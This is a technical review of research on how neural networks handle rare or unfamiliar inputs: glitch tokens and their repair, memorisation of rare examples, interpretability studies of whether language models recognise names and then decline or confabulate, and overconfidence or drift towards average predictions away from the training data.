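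Land and Bartolo could only test the behaviour of models whose weights are not public, so they asked each one to reformat a list of strings and copy every string exactly. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of the suspect tokens wrong, and then failed to distinguish their wrong output from the input. Nearly identical input vectors would produce this confusion, but only OpenAI can check them.

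Newer models still fail on many tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested whether ten models could repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it, and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one task on 29,451 of its 248,320 tokens, or 11.9%, the lowest rate of the ten. Mistral-7B had the highest rate, 19.5%, despite having the smallest vocabulary. The paper also cites user reports of such failures in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.

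On repetition alone, Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B failed on 11,733 tokens, about 20 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. This doesn't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because Tang and colleagues counted any reply that was not an exact copy, while Land and Bartolo counted a token only if its probability was below 1% on all three prompts. Tang and colleagues also tested the whole vocabulary, including fragments of characters.

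### Is rarity the only cause?

Researchers call a token a glitch token if it makes a model misbehave. The term describes the model's behaviour, whereas "under-trained" describes the token's history. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) links the two with the usual explanation that glitch tokens occur too rarely in the training text to form stable vectors. If that were the whole explanation, models with the same tokenizer and training text should fail on the same tokens.

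Models that share a tokenizer often have different glitch tokens. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave seven models the same three kinds of task and counted a token as a glitch if a model failed any of them. The 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 share a tokenizer and, according to Li and colleagues, were trained on the same dataset, but they had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, a similarity of 33.56%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also share a tokenizer, had 1,827 in common, a similarity of 65.04%.

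Rarity in the training text therefore can't be the sole cause of these failures. But many of the tokens are probably not under-trained. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whereas its chat version has at least 1,070 glitch tokens, counting only those it shares with a larger model. One of the failures was a wrong count of the letters in "Bitmap", and another was repeating the ordinary German word "wurden" as "werden". Language models have difficulty counting letters even in common tokens, because they receive a vector for the token and not its letters. In three public datasets of instructions and conversations, Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up 2.1–3.4% of the text, averaged over the models, which would be unlikely if those tokens hardly occurred in training.

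Model size or the amount of training seems to affect the number of confirmed under-trained tokens, even under Land and Bartolo's stricter test. Gemma 2B has about four times as many as Gemma 7B, although the two share a vocabulary, and Command R has about four times as many as the larger Command R+. Rarity leaves a token's vectors poorly trained, but whether the output is wrong then depends on the rest of the model and on the task.

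### Repairing a token by splitting it

If the token's vector causes the error, the model may do better when the same string is split into other tokens. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a single token that led a model to describe a game about building forts. When a space was added in the middle, the string was split into ordinary tokens, and the model correctly described a library of icons.

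Deleting the merges that create glitch tokens raised the overall failure rate in Llama 3.1 8B from 17.2% to 18.9%, because it fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones. Normal tokens break because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, removing "rastructure" prevents the tokenizer from assembling "Infrastructure", which then reaches the model in three pieces and fails the tests.

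GlitchPatch replaces faulty tokens in the tokenizer's output without changing the tokenizer itself. It prepares the replacements in advance by searching for ways to split each faulty token's bytes into tokens that passed all three tests. It ranks these splits by how often their pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, fail on extra prompts. It then runs fuller tests on the eight best splits and stores the top one if it also passes a separate set of prompts. When a user sends a text, the program looks up each token and replaces only those with a stored split.

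This repaired an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens across the ten models. Tang and colleagues also tried fixed rules on three of the models, such as undoing the last merge or splitting everything into letters, and these repaired 32–54%. The best split varies from token to token, and the method works better when it has more splits to choose from. In Qwen3.8-27B, it repaired 85.4% of tokens with one to three possible splits and 98.7% of those with more than fifty. Another 5% had no alternative split, so they could not be repaired.

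The 85.1% figure may overstate how well the method works, because the method chooses splits using the same kinds of task as the final evaluation, although the wording differs. In a more independent test, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and used them in copying tasks, code completion and questions about entities. Repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%.

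### Does the model represent the word without the token?

Accuracy on questions about entities rose from 43.7% to 69.3% after the repair, so for many strings the pieces give the model access to knowledge that the single token did not. This suggests that the model already represented those words and only the tokens were faulty. Success at repeating or spelling a string doesn't establish this, because a model can copy "fort" and "awesome" in order without having any information about the icon library.

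The model could have learned this knowledge from other spellings of the same name. Tokenization depends on spaces, capitals and punctuation, so a name may occur often in the training text while one token for it rarely does. Land and Bartolo describe this for "$PostalCodesNL", which is split differently when a space comes before it. The explanation cannot apply to every token, because some under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 come from encoded binary data and have no meaning to recover.

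Models also handle unusual splits of ordinary words. A BPE tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, so the alternatives rarely appear in training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split the prompts of 20 benchmarks at random or into single characters. The table shows the average share of their normal score that the models kept.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
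|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

A different split can even improve a model's arithmetic. Llama 3.1's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

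A model can identify a word and still fail to write fluently after it. Llama 3.1 8B's base model, which had no training in following instructions, produced garbled text when its prompt was split into single characters. OLMo 2's base model did the same, while its instruction-tuned version answered fluently. But when the task was just to repeat an oddly split word, correcting any typos, Llama's base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 92.0%, so both versions evidently had the information needed to identify the word.

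The representation can still differ from that of a normally split word. Zheng and colleagues showed the Llama models a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word with an odd split, and asked which one was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, while guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the models treat odd splits as misspellings. Base models then continue in the same misspelled style, whereas instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like. Scores near 50% could also mean that these models are bad at spotting misspellings in general.

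The inference is therefore partly right, since for many words a model can reach the right information through other tokens. But the evidence comes from outputs, so it shows that the information is available, not that the hidden states match. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier studies arguing that language models combine the pieces of a word into a higher-level representation, which would explain how other tokens can lead to the right information.

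A standard tokenizer splits words more finely in some languages than in others. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 4's tokenizer uses 1.34 tokens per word in English but 10.51 in Odia, a language of eastern India. Llama 4 was trained on these Odia splits, though, so the results on nonstandard splits don't transfer directly to them.

### Rare examples in image classifiers

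An image classifier has no vocabulary, so it has no weights set aside for a single rare picture. Rare inputs are difficult for it because the rest of the training data contains little information about them. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier may have to memorise single examples to be as accurate as possible on new data.

He treats a dataset as a mixture of subgroups, such as cars photographed from the side or from underneath. A few subgroups are large, and a long tail of others are tiny. When a picture is the only one of its kind in the training set, the learning algorithm can't determine whether it is an outlier or comes from a subgroup that will appear again. Fitting such pictures is worthwhile if enough of them come from real subgroups.

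Suppose a training set has n pictures, and 20% of all data lies in subgroups that each have frequency 1/n. There are 0.2n such subgroups, and each has a probability of n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37 of appearing exactly once in the training set. About 0.074n subgroups therefore have a single training example, and together they make up 7.4% of new data. If the other training pictures don't help predict these subgroups' labels, a classifier that ignores isolated examples can only guess on that 7.4%. A classifier that fits each isolated example and extends its label to the rest of the subgroup can classify that data correctly. It will also fit mislabelled pictures, because they look just as isolated.

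The argument depends on the data having such a tail. To check for one, researchers measure how much a network's answer on a training example depends on having trained on it:

mem(i) = Pr[a network trained on S labels x_i as y_i] − Pr[a network trained on S without example i labels x_i as y_i].

S is the training set, x_i is the picture, y_i is its label, and the probabilities are over the random choices in training. If networks get a picture right 99% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.84. An easy picture scores close to zero, because training on the other examples is enough for networks to get it right.

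Retraining many networks for every example would take far too much computation, so in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. They used the same networks to measure how much each training example affects each *test* example. On the image sets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy on some test pictures depended heavily on one memorised training picture, often a very similar one. Removing the memorised examples reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones, as the long-tail argument predicts.

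This is one reason separately trained networks disagree on particular inputs. If classifying a test picture correctly depends on a single training example, a network trained on that example will tend to get the picture right and one trained without it will tend to get it wrong, even though their average accuracy is almost the same. But leaving out one example at a time can miss small groups of similar examples. If a training set contains two nearly identical rare pictures, a network trained without one can still learn the label from the other, so both can score low.

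In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by how much a trained model helps to compress a particular text, beyond what general knowledge of language would allow. They estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Many of the texts their models memorised most contained rare tokens, often from languages other than English. A rare token can therefore still strongly affect a model's weights, provided that it occurs in training.

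## Familiar and unfamiliar names in language models

A name can be unfamiliar to a language model even if none of its tokens are under-trained. "Wilson" and "Brown" are both common words, but a model has nothing to recall about a made-up basketball player called Wilson Brown. When asked about him, it can decline to answer or invent something. Researchers have found signals in hidden states that depend on whether a name is familiar, and in some models these signals affect whether the model declines or invents an answer. They disagree about which response is the default.

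### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for these signals with sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the 2B and 9B models complete facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the names in between. These labels are rough, because a model can complete a fact correctly even if the name never appeared in its training data.

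They then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name. For each type of name, they scored a feature by taking the share of unknown names that activated it and subtracting the share of known names that did. A feature active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 for players. Each feature's overall score was its lowest across the four types, so a feature that worked only for players would rank poorly. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text. They chose the highest-scoring feature across all layers as the unknown-name feature, and found the known-name feature the same way with the subtraction reversed.

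The features that best distinguished known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the known-name feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as expected.

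To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state, h → h + αd, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They used the chat version of the 2B model and 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it did lead the model to make up answers. For example, the modified model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a question the unmodified model had declined.

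The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and a change that large may have effects that the feature never has in normal use. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing every matrix that writes to the hidden state so that none could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, so the signal existed before the developers trained the model to chat and to decline questions. That later training seems to have repurposed the signal.

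These features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. Some of these later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, these heads attended less to the name, even if it was known. Strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect. The unknown-name feature may therefore make facts harder to retrieve as well as making refusal more likely.

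### Declining as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked out a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks that computes with 30 million features, and they could describe many of these features in words. For a given prompt, they traced which features activate or inhibit others, then tested the result by changing features in the original model.

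Outside the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. This is a reasonable guess, since a sport usually follows such a phrase. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it had no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Left alone, they lead to an apology.
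2. A name adds to this effect. Its tokens and a general feature for first names activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Meanwhile, the mention of sport activates features that favour naming a sport. With Batkin, the features for declining outweigh them.
4. With Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the features for declining, and Haiku answers "Basketball".
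5. If the model recognises the name but lacks the fact, recognition can still inhibit the features for declining. The model then gives a plausible guess.

A question asking for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, illustrates the last step. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the project. None of the known-answer features were active for that question, and activating them made Haiku invent a paper.

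Other interventions gave mixed support. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them for Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, whereas the corresponding intervention in Gemma could make it decline a question about a famous player. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The evidence for the explanation of invented answers comes mainly from the Karpathy example.

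### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

The last step requires that a model can recognise a name and still lack facts about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured recognition and factual knowledge in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and the prompt asked who or what each was.

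Linear probes separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99–1.00 at every model size, before the model began its answer. Two simple measures of how concentrated an MLP block's activity is reached 0.95–1.00 without labels. Token count, which tends to differ between famous and invented names, gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.68 for athletes. The concentration measures also separated famous names from real but obscure ones (0.96–1.00), so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking strange. Invented names may also be reasonable stand-ins for rare ones, because *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave similarly on nonexistent and rare concepts.

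Factual accuracy was much lower and rose steeply with model size. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and used another language model to grade them. The table shows how many of the 42 famous athletes had five passing answers. The lenient grader allowed harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, but not significant invented achievements.

| Model | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
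|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| Bielik 7B | 10 | 24 |
| Bielik 11B | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it rarely described a famous athlete correctly on every attempt. Small models often identified the person but made up achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. This resembles Haiku's answer about Karpathy, but Brzezinka did not trace a circuit, so the cause may be different.

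Hidden states contain a weaker signal of whether an answer will be right. Among famous athletes, a probe on the 11B model separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but Brzezinka calls this result only suggestive because results varied so much between models and grading thresholds. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a similar signal in an older Gemma chat model, excluding questions the model declined to answer. Their best feature reached an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, for example that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

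### Does every model decline by default?

The Bielik models recognised names but almost never declined to answer. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply. A familiarity signal is therefore not enough to make a model decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well language models recognise names, describes one group of models that often decline and another that always write a confident biography.

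Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that some models have the opposite default to Haiku's. Kazei uses "confabulation" to mean a confident wrong answer. Kazei asked three small chat models 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it answered 102 of them incorrectly.

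A probe on the hidden state just before the reply predicted whether Qwen would decline or give a wrong answer (AUROC 0.94). A year in the question might be enough to predict this, so Kazei compared the probe with classifiers that used only features of the question. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these on Qwen and 16.3 points more accurate on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the gain of 2.2 points was within the variation between test splits.

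Kazei then examined Qwen's hidden states with an SAE of 32,768 features. Several of the features most associated with refusals reflect a style of writing, such as apology, hedging or official language. One makes the word "As" more likely, which is how most of Qwen's refusals begin ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). Adding this feature's direction to the hidden states for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly changed the first word of every response to a refusal opening.

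Only about 30% of these replies went on to decline the question. In one that didn't, a push along the probe's direction made Qwen begin its answer about the director of *Emilia Pérez* with "As of 2024", but it then named the wrong person. Forcing the first word to be "As", without changing the hidden state, produced refusals in 37% of cases. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply opens, and the rest follows from ordinary text generation. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left nearly all correct answers intact.

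The same search found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of an attempted answer. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default, that declining is a special state, and that a confabulation is an ordinary attempt to answer with the fact missing.

The search covered only one SAE at one point in the network. That SAE was trained on the base model, not the chat model that Kazei tested, and it captured only half of the variance in the hidden states. *HalluSAE* (2026), which uses a larger set of features, reports some that are consistently active when a model substitutes a wrong number or name. This is evidence against a general claim that errors leave no trace in SAE features. But a feature that responds to numbers could show the same pattern if models often get questions about numbers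 wrong, so the association doesn't show that these features mark errors.

Even if Qwen has no marker of confabulation, this doesn't contradict the account of Haiku, in which an invented answer is also an ordinary guess that appears once recognition has switched off the features for declining. The two accounts differ in that, without a signal, Haiku should decline and Qwen should answer.

### What would decide between the accounts

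Both accounts may be correct for the models they describe. Kazei suggests that the default depends on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a chat model. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined about a third of those it failed. Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and Qwen's published report describes no such stage. Kazei counts Gemma 2 among the models that decline by default, citing Ferrando and colleagues. But in their experiments the unmodified 2B model declined only some of the questions about unknown names, and in Kazei's tests it fell between Llama and Qwen.

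These models differ in more than their post-training, so Kazei proposes post-training the same base model in different ways. If post-training sets the default, the versions should differ in whether recognition features control refusals, even if they all have such features. Counting refusals alone would be less informative, because two models can decline equally often for different reasons.

Researchers would also have to examine the same token position and layers. Ferrando and colleagues found their features at the end of the name, in the middle layers. Kazei's SAE covers the end of the prompt after the last block, just before the network produces its first word. Features for familiar names could exist earlier in Qwen without appearing at that point. Kazei notes that the experiment locates where the network writes the refusal, not where it computes the decision.

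The most direct test is to inhibit recognition features while a model answers a question about a famous person. The model should start to decline if declining is the default, and keep answering, perhaps incorrectly, if answering is the default. In Haiku, this intervention sometimes produced expressions of uncertainty, which favours declining as the default, but not decisively. Nobody has reported the same test on Qwen.

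Qwen refused only questions about events after its training data ends, and nearly all such questions name a year. It may therefore be responding to recent dates rather than unfamiliar names. Asking about invented people without mentioning dates would distinguish the two explanations. A model's refusals can also differ from what its hidden state encodes about whether a question has an answer. *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents this separately from its tendency to decline.

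### True, made-up and fictional statements

Unfamiliar names also affect how well a probe can separate true statements from others. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied this in sixteen open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their statements were about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. Besides true and false statements, they used two kinds that are neither. Made-up statements contain invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Fictional statements contain names from well-known stories, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob.

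They first trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else, including artificial hidden states made of random noise. Then they relabelled the made-up statements as true, retrained the probe on the same hidden states, and counted how many of its judgments changed. They repeated this with the fictional statements. The table gives the combined results for all sixteen models, along with the average distance between each kind of statement and the true ones, computed by comparing the distributions of values in each coordinate of the hidden states.

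| Domain | Distance, made-up | Distance, fictional | Judgments changed, made-up | Judgments changed, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.58 | 2.28 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Medical uses | 0.44 | 1.30 | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | 0.33 | 1.41 | 40.6% | 8.2% |

The published figure is 8.2%, but the counts printed beside it give 9.0%. Relabelling the made-up word definitions as true made the probe reclassify many statements, mostly from true to not true.

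A small example shows why nearby statements can have this effect. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, with true statements centred at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and made-up ones at (0, 1). If made-up statements count as not true, the straight line that separates the centres with the widest margin is x − y = 0. If they count as true, the line turns by 90° to x + y = 0. A true statement at (1, −1.5) is on the true side of the first line but not the second.

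If the fictional statements were much further away, around (0, 10), the boundaries before and after relabelling would be x − 0.1y = 0 and x + 0.1y = 0. These differ by only 11°, and the statement at (1, −1.5) is on the true side of both. The probe can reclassify a distant group by turning the boundary slightly, but a group close to the others requires a large turn. In the real experiment, relabelling the made-up word definitions also often turned the boundary by nearly 90°.

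In this design, only the labels and the probe change, and the hidden states stay fixed. What Dies and colleagues call representational stability is therefore different from the stability of a hidden state when its input or network changes. Their experiment measures how statements are positioned relative to one another. It doesn't show that an unfamiliar name moves a hidden state unpredictably, or that a model would change its own answer in 40% of cases, since the changed judgments are the probe's.

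Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since the models have probably seen the fictional names in training but not the made-up ones. Other causes are possible. The dataset has 3,500 made-up word definitions and 2,448 fictional ones, so relabelling the made-up statements changes more of the training labels. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the numbers for medicine are closer (1,000 and 804) and relabelling the made-up statements still changed over nine times as many judgments. The fictional statements also differ from the others in their spelling patterns, and models may represent fiction differently because it is fiction, not because it is familiar. Testing familiar, non-fictional statements that are neither true nor false would help separate these causes.

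The made-up statements lie close to the true ones on average, but the models may still distinguish them. The average distance over all coordinates can be small even when one direction separates two groups cleanly. Probes on the Bielik models found such a direction for famous and invented names.

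## Inputs unlike the training data

A made-up name usually appears in an otherwise ordinary sentence, but some inputs are unfamiliar as a whole, such as a chest X-ray given to a classifier of animal photographs. The classifier must still divide a total probability of 1 among the animals it was trained to recognise. One group of researchers proved that confidence can approach certainty as an input moves away from the training data, while another found that predictions usually drift towards a cautious average. Both can be right because the two groups moved their inputs away from the data in different ways.

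### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the first result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region the network is affine, meaning its logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a are constant across the region.

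The outermost regions extend to infinity. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray. A neuron in the first layer then receives α(w·x) + b. Once α is large enough, the sign of this number stops changing, so ReLU either always passes it on or always sets it to zero. The first layer's outputs then change linearly with α, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Beyond some point, the ray stays in a single region and every logit changes linearly with α.

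Suppose the logits of two classes are 2α and α. The softmax function gives the first class a probability of

e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + e^α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α)),

which is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. The network has no evidence about these distant inputs. Its confidence rises only because two straight lines with different slopes move apart. Hein and colleagues proved that the same happens in almost every direction, as long as no region gives two classes identical rows in V. They consider such a coincidence hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

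Raising the softmax temperature T doesn't solve the problem. In the example, confidence becomes 1/(1 + e^(−α/T)), so with T = 10 it still reaches 0.993, but at α = 50 instead of α = 5. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the classifier's confidence on these inputs is high.

A radial basis function network gives the classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data. It scores each class by adding up terms centred on the training examples, and each term fades with distance, so far from all the examples every score is near zero. A ReLU network can also be modified to avoid confident errors on such inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that its probability dominates those of the original classes far from the data. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks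 on noise images as well as real ones. For each noise image, they searched for the nearby image that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained the network to lower that confidence. This reduced confidence on noise and on pictures from unrelated datasets, with about the same test error on the original task.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But it does show that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes it less confident by default on inputs unlike the training data.

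### Predicting numbers outside the training range

The straight lines are easier to see in a network that predicts a number. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. The curve has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so a ReLU network continues along roughly 6x − 9. This gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 51 instead of 100 at x = 10.

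Other activation functions produce different errors. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, level off outside the training range. In the network Rocha and colleagues measured, the two ends flattened near 20 and 23, although x² is 9 at both edges of the training range. The height of each plateau depends on which hidden units are still active there, and the training data don't determine it.

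GELU, an activation function common in transformers, is close to a straight line for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Fitting x² generally takes some units that grow as x increases and others that grow as x decreases, so the network's output grows in both directions. One trained network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, where the right answer is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 had outputs that grew without limit in both directions.

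Extending a straight line is correct if the target is straight beyond the training range. A ReLU network trained on |x| extrapolates almost perfectly, provided the training range includes the corner at zero. To extrapolate correctly, the network must be able to represent the target, and the training data must include all the target's corners. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it will not continue the pattern after training on three of them.

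### Drifting towards the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite behaviour in networks for images and text. They compared a network's predictions with the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would have the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. For a network that predicts a number with squared error, it is the average label.

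The experiment covered three loss functions and eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each image dataset and a transformer on the reviews. They then tested the networks on related but different data, such as sketches of ImageNet classes, skin images from another country, blurred faces, and subclasses that were missing from the training set.

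To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. They then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant guess. Predictions were generally closer to the constant guess on test sets with higher scores, and this held fairly consistently across the losses and types of network.

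The third loss function trains a network to predict both a number and the uncertainty around it. As the inputs became less familiar, the uncertainty these networks predicted grew towards the constant guess. This counts against another possible explanation for the flattening of a classifier's probabilities, that unfamiliar inputs simply make all outputs smaller.

The result concerns averages over whole test sets, so individual inputs can still receive confident wrong answers. The Amazon result also calls for caution because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident when wrong, so this choice alone would bring predictions closer to the constant guess.

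### Why unfamiliar features shrink

A layer multiplies the incoming hidden state h by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a nonlinear step. Only Wh depends on the input. Kang and colleagues explain the drift as follows:

1. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, and the hidden states of familiar inputs lie mostly along them.
2. The hidden state of an unfamiliar input lies more outside these directions, so W passes on less of it.
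3. The loss repeats from layer to layer, and the norm (length) of the input-dependent part keeps falling relative to that of a familiar input.
4. The biases stay the same whatever the input is, so they come to determine most of the output.
5. The output that the biases produce on their own is close to the best constant guess.

Suppose, for example, that three quarters of the training data belong to class A and the rest to class B. The readout gives class A a logit of 2h₁ + 1.1 and class B a logit of −2h₁, so neither logit depends on the second coordinate, h₂. A familiar hidden state (3, 0) produces logits of 7.1 and −6, which make the network almost certain of class A. An unfamiliar hidden state (0, 3) is just as long, but only its h₂ is nonzero, so the logits are 1.1 and 0. These give class A a probability of 75%, its share of the training data.

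Small losses at each layer can compound into a large one. If each layer preserved 70% as much of an unfamiliar state's length as of a familiar one's, five layers would preserve 0.7⁵, or about 17%, as much.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise. As the rotation or noise increased, Wh became shorter in the later layers, and a smaller share of the hidden state lay along the directions the weights amplify most. When they set the input-dependent part of a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced an output close to the constant guess. The same patterns appeared in a larger ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers. But they did not lengthen the shrunken hidden states to see whether confident predictions returned, so the causal link between steps 3 and 4 rests partly on the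 network's arithmetic.

They also proved a version of the result for deep ReLU networks under idealised training, with inputs of length at most 1. With enough depth and width, each weight matrix comes close to responding to a single direction, and hidden states outside that direction lead to very small outputs. A second proof adds a bias to the last layer. This bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the constant guess if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, which isn't guaranteed.

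Another measurement seems to conflict with the shrinking norms. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) measured how much each connection contributes to the neurons in a fully connected layer of an Inception network. More connections counted as significant on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, than on ordinary photographs. They attribute the increase to abnormally large activations. But they call a connection significant if its contribution exceeds a threshold proportional to the sum of the contributions to that neuron. If unfamiliar inputs produce smaller sums, as Kang and colleagues would predict, the threshold falls and more connections pass it, even if no activation has grown.

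Their other result, on how much the patterns of significant connections differ between classes, fits the drift better. The average divergence fell from 0.365 on ImageNet to 0.064 on ImageNet-R for the Inception network, from 0.227 to 0.078 for ResNet-50, and from 0.121 to 0.034 for a vision transformer. The networks therefore seem to separate the same kinds of object less clearly when the style is unfamiliar. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the figures are not perfectly comparable.

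### Inputs that move predictions the other way

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions. The first was a set of adversarial images of handwritten digits. The simple classifier could easily distinguish these from normal digits, yet they produced predictions further from the constant guess than normal digits did, and longer hidden states at every layer. This is probably because the search for a misleading image finds changes that align with the network's weights.

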